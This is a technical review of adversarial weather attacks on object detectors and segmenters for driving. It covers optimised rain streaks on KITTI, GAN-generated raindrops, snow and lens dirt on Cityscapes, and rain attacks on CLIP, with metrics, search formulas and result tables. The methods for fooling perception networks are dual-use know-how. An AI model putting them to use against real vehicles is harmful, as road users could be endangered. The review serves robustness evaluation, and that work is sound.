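# Adversarial weather attacks on object detection and semantic segmentation for driving

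## What detectors and segmenters output, and what a weather attack changes

Self-driving cars and many driver-assistance systems use neural networks to locate other road users in camera images. Rain, snow, haze and motion blur degrade those images, and the networks make more errors on them. In an adversarial weather attack, a program renders weather onto a clear image and searches for the drops, flakes or haze that make the network fail. Nobody can arrange real rain drop by drop, and *Distracting Downpour*, by Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, presents its attack as a test of worst-case conditions rather than a threat on the road. This report covers attacks on detectors, which draw boxes around objects, and segmenters, which label every pixel. Researchers have also tried such attacks on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image.

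### Boxes, pixels and their scores

A detector takes an image and returns a list of detections. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, write each detection as a triple (b, c, s), where b is a box, c is a class such as car or pedestrian, and s is a confidence score. A deployed system then discards every box whose score falls below a chosen threshold. A segmenter assigns one class to each pixel of the image. It does not separate individual objects, so two pedestrians who overlap in the image form a single region of person pixels.

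To grade a detector, evaluators first decide which predicted boxes count as hits. They use intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a pedestrian's real box is 10 pixels wide and 30 high, a predicted box of the same size placed two pixels too far to the right shares 240 pixels with it. Together the boxes cover 360 pixels, so the IoU is 0.67, which passes the common threshold of 0.5 but fails a stricter one of 0.7. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for diagnosing detection errors, sets out the remaining rules: the class must be right, and each real object can be matched to only one box, the one that overlaps it most, with every other box counted as a false alarm.

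Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are hits, and recall is the share of real objects that have a hit. Both depend on the confidence threshold. Suppose the test images contain four pedestrians and the detector returns five pedestrian boxes with scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The boxes at 0.6 and 0.3 are false alarms. At a threshold of 0.7, precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/4. At 0.5, both are 3/4. No box matches the fourth pedestrian, so recall never exceeds 3/4. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold is lowered, which here is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over classes. If the same detector has an AP of 0.91 on cars, its mAP over the two classes is 0.80. Some benchmarks also average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so mAP figures from different papers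 are often not comparable.

AP depends on the order of the scores, not their size, so it can stay the same when weather lowers them. If haze halves all five scores and changes nothing else, AP stays at 0.69, but no box reaches 0.5 any more and recall at that threshold drops from 75% to zero. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, criticize most research on detection in bad weather because mAP doesn't show the miss rate at the deployed threshold. They set the threshold of a YOLOv8x detector (YOLO is a widely used family of fast detectors) on clear daytime images so that it would miss at most 20% of objects. At night it missed 28% to 36%. Lower thresholds brought the miss rate back to 20% or less but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. They also point out that a miss leaves no trace at run time, while a false alarm may show up as an unnecessary slowdown.

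mAP also mixes kinds of error. A detector can lose the same number of points by missing objects, by misplacing boxes, by naming the wrong class or by reporting objects that are not there. Bolya and colleagues sort the errors into six types, one of them the plain miss, and measure how much mAP would rise if each type alone were corrected. Few attack papers report anything so fine, which is a reason to ask for recall next to mAP wherever a paper gives it.

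For segmenters, the usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). The IoU of a class is the number of pixels that have that class in both the prediction and the truth, divided by the number that have it in either. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 90 of them road and 10 person, and the segmenter labels half of the person as road and gets everything else right. The IoU is 90/95, or 95%, for road and 5/10, or 50%, for person, so the mIoU is 72%, although 95% of the pixels are correct. Averaging over classes gives small classes the same weight as large ones, but the mean can still obscure large differences between classes. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) tested a segmenter trained only on the mostly clear images of the Cityscapes dataset on real fog, night, rain and snow. It scored 38.0 mIoU, with IoUs of 71.9 for road, 43.1 for person and 22.1 for rider.

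### The attack as a search

Write x for a clear image, y for its correct labels, f for the model and L for its loss, the number that training pushes down and that grows as predictions get worse. Let r(x, w) be the image after a renderer has added weather with parameters w: the position and brightness of snowflakes, say, or the density of haze. Let W be the set of parameter values that the attacker allows. The attack is then

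maximise over w in W: L( f( r(x, w) ), y )

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) states the problem in this general form, for any "model of natural variation" that turns one image into another. Its experiments are on classifiers.

The search usually starts from random weather. The program renders it, runs the model, and computes the loss and its gradient, which shows how to change each weather parameter to raise the loss. It then takes a small step in that direction, keeps the parameters within their limits and repeats. In *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* (Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020), the search runs for 20 rounds and keeps the most damaging image. This method requires a renderer that gradients can pass through, and building one was much of the work in *Distracting Downpour*.

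A classifier has one output to attack, but a detector has several. Zhai and colleagues note that an attacker can target class labels, boxes or confidence scores. The choice affects whether objects vanish, move or are mislabelled. Some attacks minimise the distance to a specific false output instead of making the output as wrong as possible. A segmenter's loss combines errors from every pixel, and how an attack averages them affects its results.

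An attack that uses the gradients of the model under test is a white-box attack, and it requires full knowledge of the model's architecture, weights and loss. Running the finished images through a different model, whose gradients the attacker never used, tests whether the attack transfers.

### What to compare an attack with

Most research on adversarial examples concerns norm-bounded attacks, which may change any pixel but only by a tiny amount. Robey and colleagues show that these attacks fit the same formula, with r(x, w) = x + w, where w contains one number per pixel and colour channel and W is the set of every w whose size under some norm is at most ε. Weather can instead change pixels drastically, but it typically has far fewer free parameters than the image has pixels, so the attacker can make large changes only in certain patterns.

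Papers on weather attacks often report that their attack matches or beats a norm-bounded one. That comparison changes both the type and the size of the distortion, and both attacks are optimised, so it cannot separate the harm done by the optimiser from the harm done by the weather. Results for optical flow, the task of estimating how each pixel moves between two video frames, show that a model's vulnerability to one attack is a poor guide to its vulnerability to the other. Schmalfuss and colleagues measured how far, on average, each attack shifted the estimated motion. For FlowFormer, the shift was 14.7 under a norm-bounded attack and 7.1 under adversarial snow. For the older FlowNet2, snow had the larger effect, with a shift of 16.8 compared with 11.8 under the norm-bounded attack.

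Random weather is the control that isolates the effect of optimisation. It uses the same renderer, the same set W and the same strength as the attack, but draws its parameters at random. Only the damage the attack does beyond this control is due to the search. A stricter version draws as many random settings as the attack took steps and keeps the worst, because random search also finds bad cases given enough tries.

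Zhai and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on classifiers. They attacked Inception v3 and measured the share of images on which each type of rain led to a wrong label. They then passed the same images to three other networks.

| Network | Ordinary rain, light | Adversarial rain, light | Ordinary rain, heavier | Adversarial rain, heavier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (white-box) | 39.3% | 81.5% | 45.5% | 98.6% |
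| Inception v4 (transfer) | 38.5% | 46.7% | 43.2% | 54.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 (transfer) | 36.4% | 41.8% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| Xception (transfer) | 38.8% | 53.0% | 44.0% | 62.5% |

Optimising the rain adds 42 to 53 percentage points to the effect of ordinary rain on the attacked network, and 5 to 19 points on the others. So most of the extra damage came from fitting the rain to one network's peculiarities, at least with this optimiser. A different optimiser, designed for transfer, produced rain that fooled Inception v4 on 76.4% of images. In the control, Zhai and colleagues matched ordinary rain to adversarial rain by the area the streaks cover, but they took the ordinary streaks from an existing method for rendering rain, so differences in brightness or shape may account for part of the gap.

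The optical flow experiments have a cleaner control because the attack starts from the random particles. In one test with 3,000 grey particles, the random particles shifted the output of FlowNet2 by 10.2 and the optimised ones shifted it by 14.2, or 1.4 times as much. For another model, GMA, the shifts were 3.8 and 9.5, a factor of 2.5. Inspecting the images cannot replace this control. Schmalfuss and colleagues report that human observers could not tell the optimised particles from random ones, because their positions hardly differ.

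Adversarial patches are a separate subject from adversarial weather. A patch is a printed pattern that an attacker optimises and fixes to a truck, a roof or a jacket, and it has to work despite the weather. Zhu and colleagues list weather among the factors that weaken patches. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), which uses a patch on one vehicle to steer another off its course, the attack failed when heavy rain blurred the victim's camera view. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, added simulated weather while optimising patches against an aerial detector, and found that this did not necessarily make the patches stronger. *AdvSerial* (2026) puts patterns on clothing and tests whether they still hide pedestrians in different weather. None of these attacks optimises the weather, so their success rates in rain or fog do not measure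 how well adversarial weather attacks work.

### Training against the attack, and measuring what it restores

The standard defence, adversarial training, places the attack inside the training loop. With θ for the model's weights, the problem becomes

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over w in W of L( f( r(x, w); θ ), y ) ]

For each training image, an inner search looks for the weather that most increases the loss under the current weights, and an outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The formula comes from work on norm-bounded attacks, and Robey and colleagues replaced the bounded noise with weather and other natural changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the outer minimization is generally not convex and the inner maximization is generally not concave, which rules out an exact solution in practice. Training programs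 therefore approximate the inner maximum with a few gradient steps or the worst of several random draws.

Replacing the inner maximum in adversarial training with a single random draw gives ordinary training on random weather. This is the control for a defence, just as random weather is the control for an attack, and it can be hard to beat. Schmalfuss and colleagues added random snow to half of the frames in one training stage of the optical flow model RAFT, and the damage from adversarial snow fell from 9.9 to 3.8 without any adversarial training.

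Papers on defences report results on different models, datasets and scales. The share of loss recovered makes these results roughly comparable. It is the score that a defence restores under attack divided by the score that the attack removed. "Loss" here means lost accuracy, not the L above. For example, suppose an attack lowers a detector's mAP from 60 to 20, and a defence raises the attacked score to 45. The defence restores 25 of the 40 lost points, so the share recovered is 62.5%.

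The ratio ignores any performance lost in clear weather, so a model that recovers 62.5% but drops from 60 to 52 on clear images scores the same as one that recovers 62.5% and stays at 60. It is also erratic when the attack did little, because regaining one point out of two lost counts as 50%. Its meaning also depends on where the attacked images came from. If the evaluators reuse images optimised against the undefended model, they are testing transfer, and a fresh white-box attack on the defended model may well give a lower figure.

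### The datasets

KITTI, recorded in and around the German city of Karlsruhe, is among the oldest driving benchmarks still in use. Its detection set has boxes for cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and Zhai and colleagues used 7,480 of its images. Cityscapes, the standard set for segmentation, contains street scenes that Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues collected from 50 cities (*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, 2016). It has 5,000 finely labelled images with 19 classes. *Semantic Segmentation for Urban-Scene Images* (2021) splits these images into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. Both datasets consist mostly of daytime images in clear weather.

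*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) introduced Foggy Cityscapes, which adds synthetic fog to Cityscapes images at five fixed densities, and Foggy Driving, a set of 101 real foggy scenes. The synthetic fog follows a physical formula and was not optimised against a model, so it is a control rather than an attack.

BDD100K, a large collection of American driving footage, contains real bad weather, but unevenly. About 40% of its detection images were taken at night. Sakaridis and colleagues count 1,346 images in adverse conditions among the 10,000 with pixel labels, including only 23 in fog. They also report severe errors in the labels. They created ACDC to address that gap, with 4,006 real images split almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow, and the same 19 classes as Cityscapes.

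Most attack papers use clear images because the renderer requires a clean original and the damage is the difference between scores on the same scene with and without the added weather. Such pairs are rare in real weather data. ACDC comes closest because it pairs each bad-weather image with a clear one, but the clear image comes from a separate drive along the same route, with a slightly different viewpoint and different traffic.

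## Rain streaks optimised against a detector on KITTI

Zhai and colleagues tested their adversarial rain on detectors as well as classifiers. On KITTI, it cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN, a standard detector of the period, from 74.6 to 5.6. The attacked images are meant to look like photographs taken in rain, but whether this drop shows how much harm rain can do depends on how the streaks are made and what the attack was compared with.

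### From bright points to streaks

A raindrop appears as a line in a photograph because it keeps falling while the shutter is open. The generator imitates that exposure. It starts from a sparse pattern of bright points on black, the noise, and makes N copies of it. Each copy is shifted slightly further in the direction of the fall, and the generator then adds the copies together. Write n(p) for the brightness of the noise at pixel p, and d for the small shift between one copy and the next. Leaving aside the kernel, which comes in below, the rain layer is in outline

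rain(p) = n(p) + n(p − d) + n(p − 2d) + … + n(p − (N − 1)d)

Ten copies, each shifted one pixel further down, turn a single bright point into a vertical line ten pixels long. Where two streaks cross, their brightness adds up. The program lays the finished layer over the clear photograph.

The attack tunes three factors. The noise determines where the streaks lie and how bright each one is. The direction determines their slant, as wind would. The streak kernel, a small grid of weights, determines the shape of each streak. The search keeps each factor within a limit. Without a limit on the noise, the attack could most easily defeat a detector by turning the image white. Without a limit on the direction, the streaks could be horizontal.

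All of these operations are shifts and weighted sums, so gradients can pass through them. One point of noise brightens N pixels, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients at those N pixels. The search therefore brightens a point when brightening the whole streak raises the loss, even if leaving some of the streak's pixels dark would have raised it more.

### The search against a detector

Faster R-CNN works in two stages, and an attacker can target both. A backbone network, here VGG16, turns the image into a grid of features. A region proposal network then marks where objects may be, and a second network classifies each proposal and adjusts its box. One-stage detectors use a single network to find and classify objects. One example is YOLOv3, which Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues (2023) attack in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems*. For each detection, it returns a box,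 a class and a score for whether the box contains an object.

The rain attack runs the gradient loop for 20 rounds, adjusting the three factors to raise Faster R-CNN's class, box and proposal losses.

The three losses correspond to different failures. If the proposal network no longer marks a pedestrian, the second stage never processes that part of the image, so the detector misses the pedestrian. If the class loss rises, the detector may still find the pedestrian but label it a cyclist. A higher box loss can leave the class correct but shift the box until it overlaps the object too little to count as a detection. An mAP of 5.6 could result from any mixture of these failures, which have very different consequences for a car that has to brake.

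Zhai and colleagues built this loop on RAP, an earlier attack that adds faint noise to the pixels and mainly targets the proposal network. Their two baselines are RAP itself and UEA, which trains a separate network to produce the noise in a single pass instead of running a new search for each image.

### What happened on KITTI

The attack lowered the detector's score of 74.6 by 69 points, or 92%. Zhai and colleagues then tested the same kind of rain on detectors with four other backbones, whose gradients the attack had not used. These detectors scored between 11.8 and 18.2 under attack.

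The gap between white-box attack and transfer is unusually small for the detectors. Under attack, those that the rain was not optimised against scored only 6 to 13 points above the one it was. The gap was larger among the classifiers, where the heavier adversarial rain fooled the attacked network on nearly all images and the three others on 50% to 62.5%.

The small gap has two plausible explanations, with opposite implications. The detectors may share a weakness, since an attack aimed at the proposal stage can exploit a component that detectors of this design have in common, whatever their backbone. In that case the optimiser found a general weakness, and the result is more worrying than the classifier figures suggest. Alternatively, the rain may do most of the damage by itself. Heavy streaks hide edges and small objects from every detector, so it would matter little which detector's gradients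 were used to place them.

Zhai and colleagues also attacked detectors on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. This extends the attack beyond road scenes, but it doesn't help distinguish between the two explanations, because the same control is missing from the detection experiments on both datasets.

### The missing control

Zhai and colleagues compared adversarial rain with random rain of the same magnitude only on classifiers. Random rain at the heavier setting fooled Inception v3 on 45.5% of images, against 98.6% for adversarial rain. They tested the detectors on clear images and optimised rain, but not on random rain.

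The published figures don't show how much of the VGG16 detector's 69-point loss in mAP is due to the optimiser rather than to rain in general. If random rain would have left the detector at 60 mAP, the optimiser would account for 54 of the lost points, and the detector would have a weakness that rain would rarely hit by chance. The optimiser would account for only 14 points if random rain would have left the detector at 20 mAP, which would mean that the detector is bad in rain generally.

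The classifier results give some reason to take the second case seriously, at least for the transferred attacks. On the three networks not used to optimise the attack, ordinary rain produced error rates 70% to 83% as high as adversarial rain did. If detectors behave similarly, ordinary rain would have caused most of the drop on the four other backbones. But detectors may behave differently. A classifier can often recognise an object from the parts that the streaks leave visible, while a detector must also place a box around it, and KITTI contains many distant cars and pedestrians that cover few pixels.

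The two noise baselines cannot fill this gap, because their noise is optimised too. RAP is the more informative baseline because the rain attack uses its loop. Comparing the rain attack with RAP therefore keeps the attack method roughly constant while changing what the attacker may alter.

Random rain is still not a sufficient test. *Evaluating Worst Case Adversarial Weather Perturbations Robustness* argues that many evaluations of defences are too optimistic because they use random weather, which is uninformative about the worst case. The Inception v3 figures support this, since testing with ordinary rain alone would have missed more than half of the failures that the search could produce. A convincing experiment needs both random and optimised rain, but the detection half of this one used only optimised rain.

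### How much like pixel noise the streaks are

The noise factor raises a second doubt. The direction and kernel describe recognisable properties of rain, but the noise is a long list of brightness values that the search can tune separately. A KITTI image has roughly 1,240 by 375 pixels, so if one pixel in a hundred held a bright point, the attacker would have about 4,700 values to adjust. With that many, the search may be producing a faint adversarial pattern that happens to consist of streaks.

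When N = 1 in the streak formula, there is no smearing and the rain layer is simply the noise. The attack would then be a pixel attack that can only brighten, and only at some points. As N grows, each pixel becomes tied to its neighbours along the direction of the fall. A norm-bounded attack can alternate between light and dark from one pixel to the next, but such a pattern averages out along a streak. Neighbouring parallel streaks can still have quite different brightness, so the attacker keeps nearly the freedom of a pixel attack across the streaks, except where the kernel is wide enough to blur them together.

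Experiments on optical flow show that an attack can be effective by changing brightness alone. In one run of their test with 3,000 grey particles, Schmalfuss and colleagues let the optimiser change the particles' colour and transparency but not their positions. The shift in FlowNet2's output rose from 10.2 to 14.1, compared with 14.2 when the optimiser could also move the particles. RAFT was the most affected by this restriction, but tuning colour and transparency still gave about 79% of the full gain. For three of the six models, tuning only these two properties produced a slightly stronger attack than tuning everything together, presumably because the larger search is harder.

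So an attacker can do most of the damage by choosing how bright each flake is. Real raindrops also vary in brightness, since they differ in size and distance and catch the light differently, but this variation isn't coordinated with a network's gradients. The particles were also more constrained than the KITTI streaks, because they had positions in three-dimensional space and disappeared behind nearer objects. If changing brightness was enough there, it may well be enough for streaks drawn flat on the image, although estimating motion is a different task from detecting cars.

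A simple test would be to shuffle the brightness values among the streaks of the finished adversarial rain, keeping its direction and kernel. The total brightness and look of the rain would stay the same. If the detector recovered, the damage would have come from the specific pattern of brightness values across the streaks. If its score stayed near 5.6, the damage would have come from the amount and shape of the rain, and the result would be more relevant to driving in bad weather.

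Schmalfuss and colleagues point out that earlier weather attacks worked on single images and that nearly all of them ignored the geometry of the scene. KITTI's cameras took ten frames a second, and a large raindrop falls more than half a metre between frames, so streaks fitted to one frame would have moved or left the picture by the next. Real rain would have to form ten different harmful patterns in a row to reproduce the attack over a second of driving. If a detector fails on one frame and recovers on the next, a car's tracking software may still be able to follow the object, but it has no such chance if the detector fails in any heavy rain. This difference is another reason the missing control matters.

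### The watering can

Zhai and colleagues also tried their idea physically, using a watering can instead of a renderer. This tests only whether water falling in front of a camera can disturb a network much as rendered streaks do, but an example in which it does makes the threat more believable.

A watering can cannot reproduce the optimised pattern in the physical world. The person tilting it controls roughly how much water falls and at what angle, which correspond to the rain's density and direction, but not the brightness of individual drops. A network that fails under the can has therefore failed under something close to random rain with a well-chosen slant. That would be useful evidence if it were reported with the number of pours, the number of failures, and how often the network failed on the same scene when the water fell from a different angle. Without such numbers, a picture of a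 successful trial shows that failure is possible but not how common it is. Water from a can also falls close to the camera and from a small height, so its drops are slower than rain and its streaks shorter at the same shutter speed.

### What followed

Few researchers followed up on this work. In their 2023 overview of weather attacks, Schmalfuss and colleagues list only three that target object detection: Zhai and colleagues' rain attack, a 2022 attack by Gao and colleagues that assembles its patterns by "patch quilting", and an attack from a 2022 workshop paper that they class as a rain attack.

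The workshop paper turns out to have a different subject. Sava, Schulze and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Transformations on Physical Adversarial Attacks*, study adversarial patterns that have to work in front of a real camera. The usual method for making them is Expectation over Transformation. While optimising the pattern, the program applies random changes that imitate the physical world, such as a different brightness or a rotation, and looks for a pattern that succeeds on average over all of them. Written next to the rain attack, with δ for the pattern and t for a random transformation, the difference is plain:

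rain attack: maximise over the weather w the loss on r(x, w)

physical pattern: maximise over the pattern δ the average, over random t, of the loss on t(x + δ)

The loss here is whatever the attacker wants to increase. The attacker chooses the weather in the first line, whereas in the second, weather could enter only through t, as another condition under which the pattern must still work.

Sava and colleagues asked which of these simulated changes matter. Some were essential for every target class but did not guarantee success by themselves. These also seemed to produce shapes in the pattern that resemble the target. Others helped only in some situations, for example at long range but not close up. Sava's bachelor's thesis, *Robust Physical Attacks on Neural Networks* (2021), had reached a similar result for an object detector. Răduţoiu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2022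 paper, say that most methods Sava and colleagues reviewed rely on image filters and simple geometric changes.

The 2022 paper's tests vary distance and angle, and its abstract mentions neither rain nor a driving dataset. Răduţoiu and colleagues came closer to driving conditions by testing printed patches against three cameras arranged like a car's front cameras, but they worked in a laboratory, with filters for brightness, contrast, hue and blur. Neither paper shows whether a detector that fails under optimised streaks would also fail under random ones.

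*A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) returns to optimised rain but attacks vision-language models, which connect images with text. Its main targets are versions of CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with short descriptions and choosing the closest.

Their rain has far fewer free parameters than the KITTI streaks. Six numbers set its intensity, density, length, width, direction and blur. Further parameters set the position, strength and radius of each of several soft pools of light. The search first keeps the drops fixed and adjusts only how strongly the rain layer covers the photograph, up to a maximum weight of 70%. It then uses CMA-ES to tune the rain and lighting together. This gradient-free method tries a batch of settings, keeps the better ones and draws the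 next batch near them. Penalties discourage settings that change the picture too much.

Hu and colleagues measured classification accuracy on 300 COCO images and compared their attack with ITA, an earlier one that changes only the lighting.

| Model | Clear images | Lighting attack (ITA) | Rain and lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 46% | 35% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 64% | 42% |
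| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 84% | 58% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 51% | 54% |

The full attack lowered the four models' scores by 39 to 62 points. Without the lighting, the drop was 27 to 45 points, and without the multi-scale raindrops it was 12 to 20. The same images also lowered the scores of six models that write captions or answer questions about pictures, by 22 to 34 points on captions and 27 to 33 on questions. These six models use the same image encoders as two of the CLIP versions, so the result is weaker evidence of transfer than six models with separate encoders would give.

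This attack helps address the doubt about pixel noise. It adjusts the whole rain layer with six numbers, too few to encode a pattern of thousands of brightness values, yet accuracy fell steeply. Rain can evidently fool a model through its overall appearance, at least when the attacker also controls the lighting.

It is less helpful on the missing control, since the baselines are again other attacks (ITA, shadows and natural light). The first stage comes closest to a control, because it does not change the shape or position of the drops. At its best setting, it fooled Meta-CLIP on 12.7% of images, while the full attack lowered that model's accuracy by 56 points. This suggests that the search in the second stage accounts for much of the attack's effect. But the second stage also adds the lighting and may make the rain denser, so this is not a comparison of rain at equal strength.

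The experiment also includes no road scenes. Its 30 categories include buses, motorcycles, traffic lights and stop signs, as well as pizzas and teddy bears, but no cars, bicycles or people. The models had to name what a picture shows, which they can do correctly without finding a pedestrian at its edge.

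## Raindrops, snowflakes and dirt on the lens, tested on Cityscapes

A raindrop on the lens stays in the same part of the picture until it runs or dries, while falling rain moves from one video frame to the next. In *Scale-free Photo-realistic Adversarial Pattern Attack*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2022) optimised raindrops and lens dirt as well as snowflakes and rain streaks. Schmalfuss and colleagues include this attack in their short list of weather attacks on detectors, under the name "patch quilting". On the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, it cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 40.3 to between 4.2 and 5.8, depending on the pattern. Three other studies of weather on the lens, discussed below, tested only classifiers.

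### A mask for each object

Gao and colleagues also attacked Mask R-CNN, which performs instance segmentation. Like a detector, an instance segmentation model finds individual objects and gives each a class and a confidence score. It also gives each object a mask, the set of pixels that belong to it. Two overlapping pedestrians get separate masks, whereas semantic segmentation would merge them into one region. Road and sky usually get no mask because they are not countable objects.

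Mask R-CNN is Faster R-CNN with an extra branch that predicts a mask inside each box. If it proposes no box for a pedestrian, it predicts no mask either, so an attack that makes a detector miss objects can work on Mask R-CNN in the same way. Its masks are also scored with mAP, using the overlap of masks instead of boxes.

Both models came pretrained from OpenMMLab, an open-source collection of vision models. A copy of its documentation hosted by Tricolops lists a box score of 40.3 for Faster R-CNN and a mask score of 36.4 for Mask R-CNN, which match the clean scores in the attack paper. These scores are averaged over ten IoU thresholds, following the COCO benchmark, so the 40.3 does not show that this detector is worse than the one that scored 74.6 on KITTI.

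### A generator that can cover any image

The patterns come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. The discriminator learns to tell generated pictures from training examples, while the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator misclassifies as training examples.

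Gao and colleagues trained a separate generator for each of the four patterns, on 2,000 examples each. They produced the rain streaks with a physical model and took the snow from an existing dataset. For raindrops, they used a texture-synthesis program to make 2,000 variants of one picture from the internet. For dirt, they scattered 30 to 60 white points on a dark background and blurred them, rather than using images from a real dirty lens. Each generator can only become as realistic as its examples.

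An ordinary generator produces pictures of one size, and stretching them over a wide street scene would distort the drops. Gao and colleagues instead divide the image into a grid of square patches, 64 pixels wide for streaks and snow and 32 for drops and dirt. Three generators fill the grid:

1. One generator fills every other cell of every other row with independent patches.
2. Another fills the gaps in those rows, with the patches to the left and right as additional input.
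3. The last fills the empty rows, with the patches above and below as additional input.

During training, the discriminator also receives random crops that cross the joins, which penalizes the generators for visible seams. The program trims anything that extends beyond the image.

This design assumes that each patch depends only on its neighbours. That suits separate drops, since the shapes of drops far apart in the image are largely unrelated. It doesn't capture larger structures, such as wiper smears or water collecting along the bottom of a windscreen.

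### 300 steps through the generator

Once training is over, the generator's weights stay fixed. Write G for the finished generator and w for its latent vectors, which are now the weather parameters. For raindrops and snow, the attacked image is

r(x, w) = x + 0.3 · G(w)

For dirt, the factor is −0.3, so the dirt darkens the picture. The streaks use a different overlay that accounts for the distance to each part of the scene. The simulated drops only brighten the pixels underneath, whereas a real drop on a lens bends and blurs the light passing through it.

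At each step, the program renders the pattern, runs the model and computes the training loss. It then passes the gradient back through the model and the generator to w, and changes w to raise the loss. It repeats this 300 times for each image, compared with 20 rounds in the KITTI rain attack. Because the search changes pixels only through w, it can only produce patterns that the generator can draw.

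The search still has a lot of freedom. Each latent vector has 128 numbers, and a Cityscapes image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels needs 512 of the larger patches or 2,048 of the smaller ones. With one vector per patch, the search adjusts about 65,000 numbers for streaks and snow and 262,000 for drops and dirt. The KITTI streaks had perhaps a few thousand, and Hu and colleagues' rain layer had six. The doubt about pixel noise applies here too, although the generator rules out most noise-like patterns.

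Gao and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers with rain streaks from generators whose latent vectors had 8, 32, 128 or 512 numbers. Accuracy under attack fell as the vectors grew longer and levelled off above 128, so some of the attack's strength comes from the number of values it can tune, not just from the look of rain.

The evidence that the results look natural is weak. The update rule does not limit how far w can move from the random values used in training. Gao and colleagues report no test with human observers and rely on three automatic measures of image quality. On one of these, PIQE, images with adversarial streaks scored slightly better than the clean originals (30.5 against 32.1, where lower is better), so it is a poor measure of what a person would notice.

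### Scores by pattern and by model

In the detection experiment, Gao and colleagues optimised each pattern against Faster R-CNN, then tested the resulting images on YOLOv3 and Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector. The table gives mAP for these patterns and for three earlier attacks. DPatch and AdvPatch each alter one region of the image, and UAP adds a faint noise pattern across the whole image.

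| Images | Faster R-CNN (white-box) | Deformable DETR (transfer) | YOLOv3 (transfer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40.3 | 46.6 | 32.8 |
| DPatch | 8.8 | 20.2 | 12.3 |
| AdvPatch | 5.5 | 15.4 | 12.5 |
| UAP | 12.1 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Rain streaks | 4.2 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| Lens dirt | 5.3 | 12.4 | 10.2 |
| Snowflakes | 4.9 | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| Raindrops | 5.8 | 11.0 | 7.7 |

The white-box scores for snowflakes and raindrops are swapped elsewhere in the paper, so the order of those two is uncertain. The order hardly matters, since all four patterns reduce the attacked detector's score to almost zero. AdvPatch reduces it about as much. The weather patterns stand out on the two other detectors, where they removed 69% to 80% of the clean score.

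The second experiment targeted Mask R-CNN. PointRend and SOLO are also instance segmentation models, and the last column shows transfer from predicting masks to predicting boxes.

| Images | Mask R-CNN (white-box) | PointRend (transfer) | SOLO (transfer) | Faster R-CNN (transfer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 36.4 | 37.1 | 34.9 | 40.3 |
| UAP | 6.3 | 9.7 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| Rain streaks | 2.1 | 7.8 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
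| Lens dirt | 3.0 | 10.1 | 9.4 | 10.1 |
| Snowflakes | 2.4 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| Raindrops | 2.5 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 9.4 |

The universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), a single noise pattern meant for every image, did almost as much damage here as the weather patterns, and more than lens dirt on both PointRend and SOLO. However, each weather pattern had 300 steps to adapt to its own image, and neither Cityscapes experiment includes a norm-bounded attack with the same advantage.

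In the other direction, from Faster R-CNN to Mask R-CNN, streaks left a mask score of 5.1, raindrops 5.5 and dirt 7.7. Gao and colleagues present this as transfer between tasks, but the two models are closely related. OpenMMLab's versions share a backbone design, and both started from weights trained on COCO and use a region proposal network. The patterns did somewhat less damage to YOLOv3 and Deformable DETR, which are a harder test of transfer.

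Gao and colleagues report only mAP, with neither recall nor scores for separate classes.

They also passed the attacked images through five filters designed to remove adversarial noise, including JPEG compression and two GANs. For Faster R-CNN, the best filter recovered at most 13% of the mAP lost to any weather pattern, compared with 40% of the mAP lost to DPatch. Results for weather and faint noise differed most on ResNet-18, a classifier. JPEG compression raised its accuracy from 0% to 64% under a norm-bounded attack, but only from 2.3% to 9.7% under adversarial raindrops. Compression discards fine detail, so it doesn't remove a drop many pixels wide.

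### The contrast with ImageNet

The white-box attack was equally effective on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, where the four patterns cut the accuracy of the classifier VGG-19 from 68.3% to between 2.1% and 4.3%. When Gao and colleagues gave the same attacked images to four other classifiers, accuracy fell by 16 to 22 points, to between 47% and 56%. The transferred attack lowered the classifiers' scores by 22% to 30% relative to clean images, compared with 69% to 80% for the detectors.

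Zhai and colleagues' rain had the same uneven effect, and again it is unclear whether detectors share a weakness or the patterns harm any detector wherever they fall. The scoring could also widen the gap, because a classifier has to get only one label right, often for an object that fills the frame, while mAP over ten IoU thresholds drops as soon as boxes fit loosely. Many objects in Cityscapes are also small.

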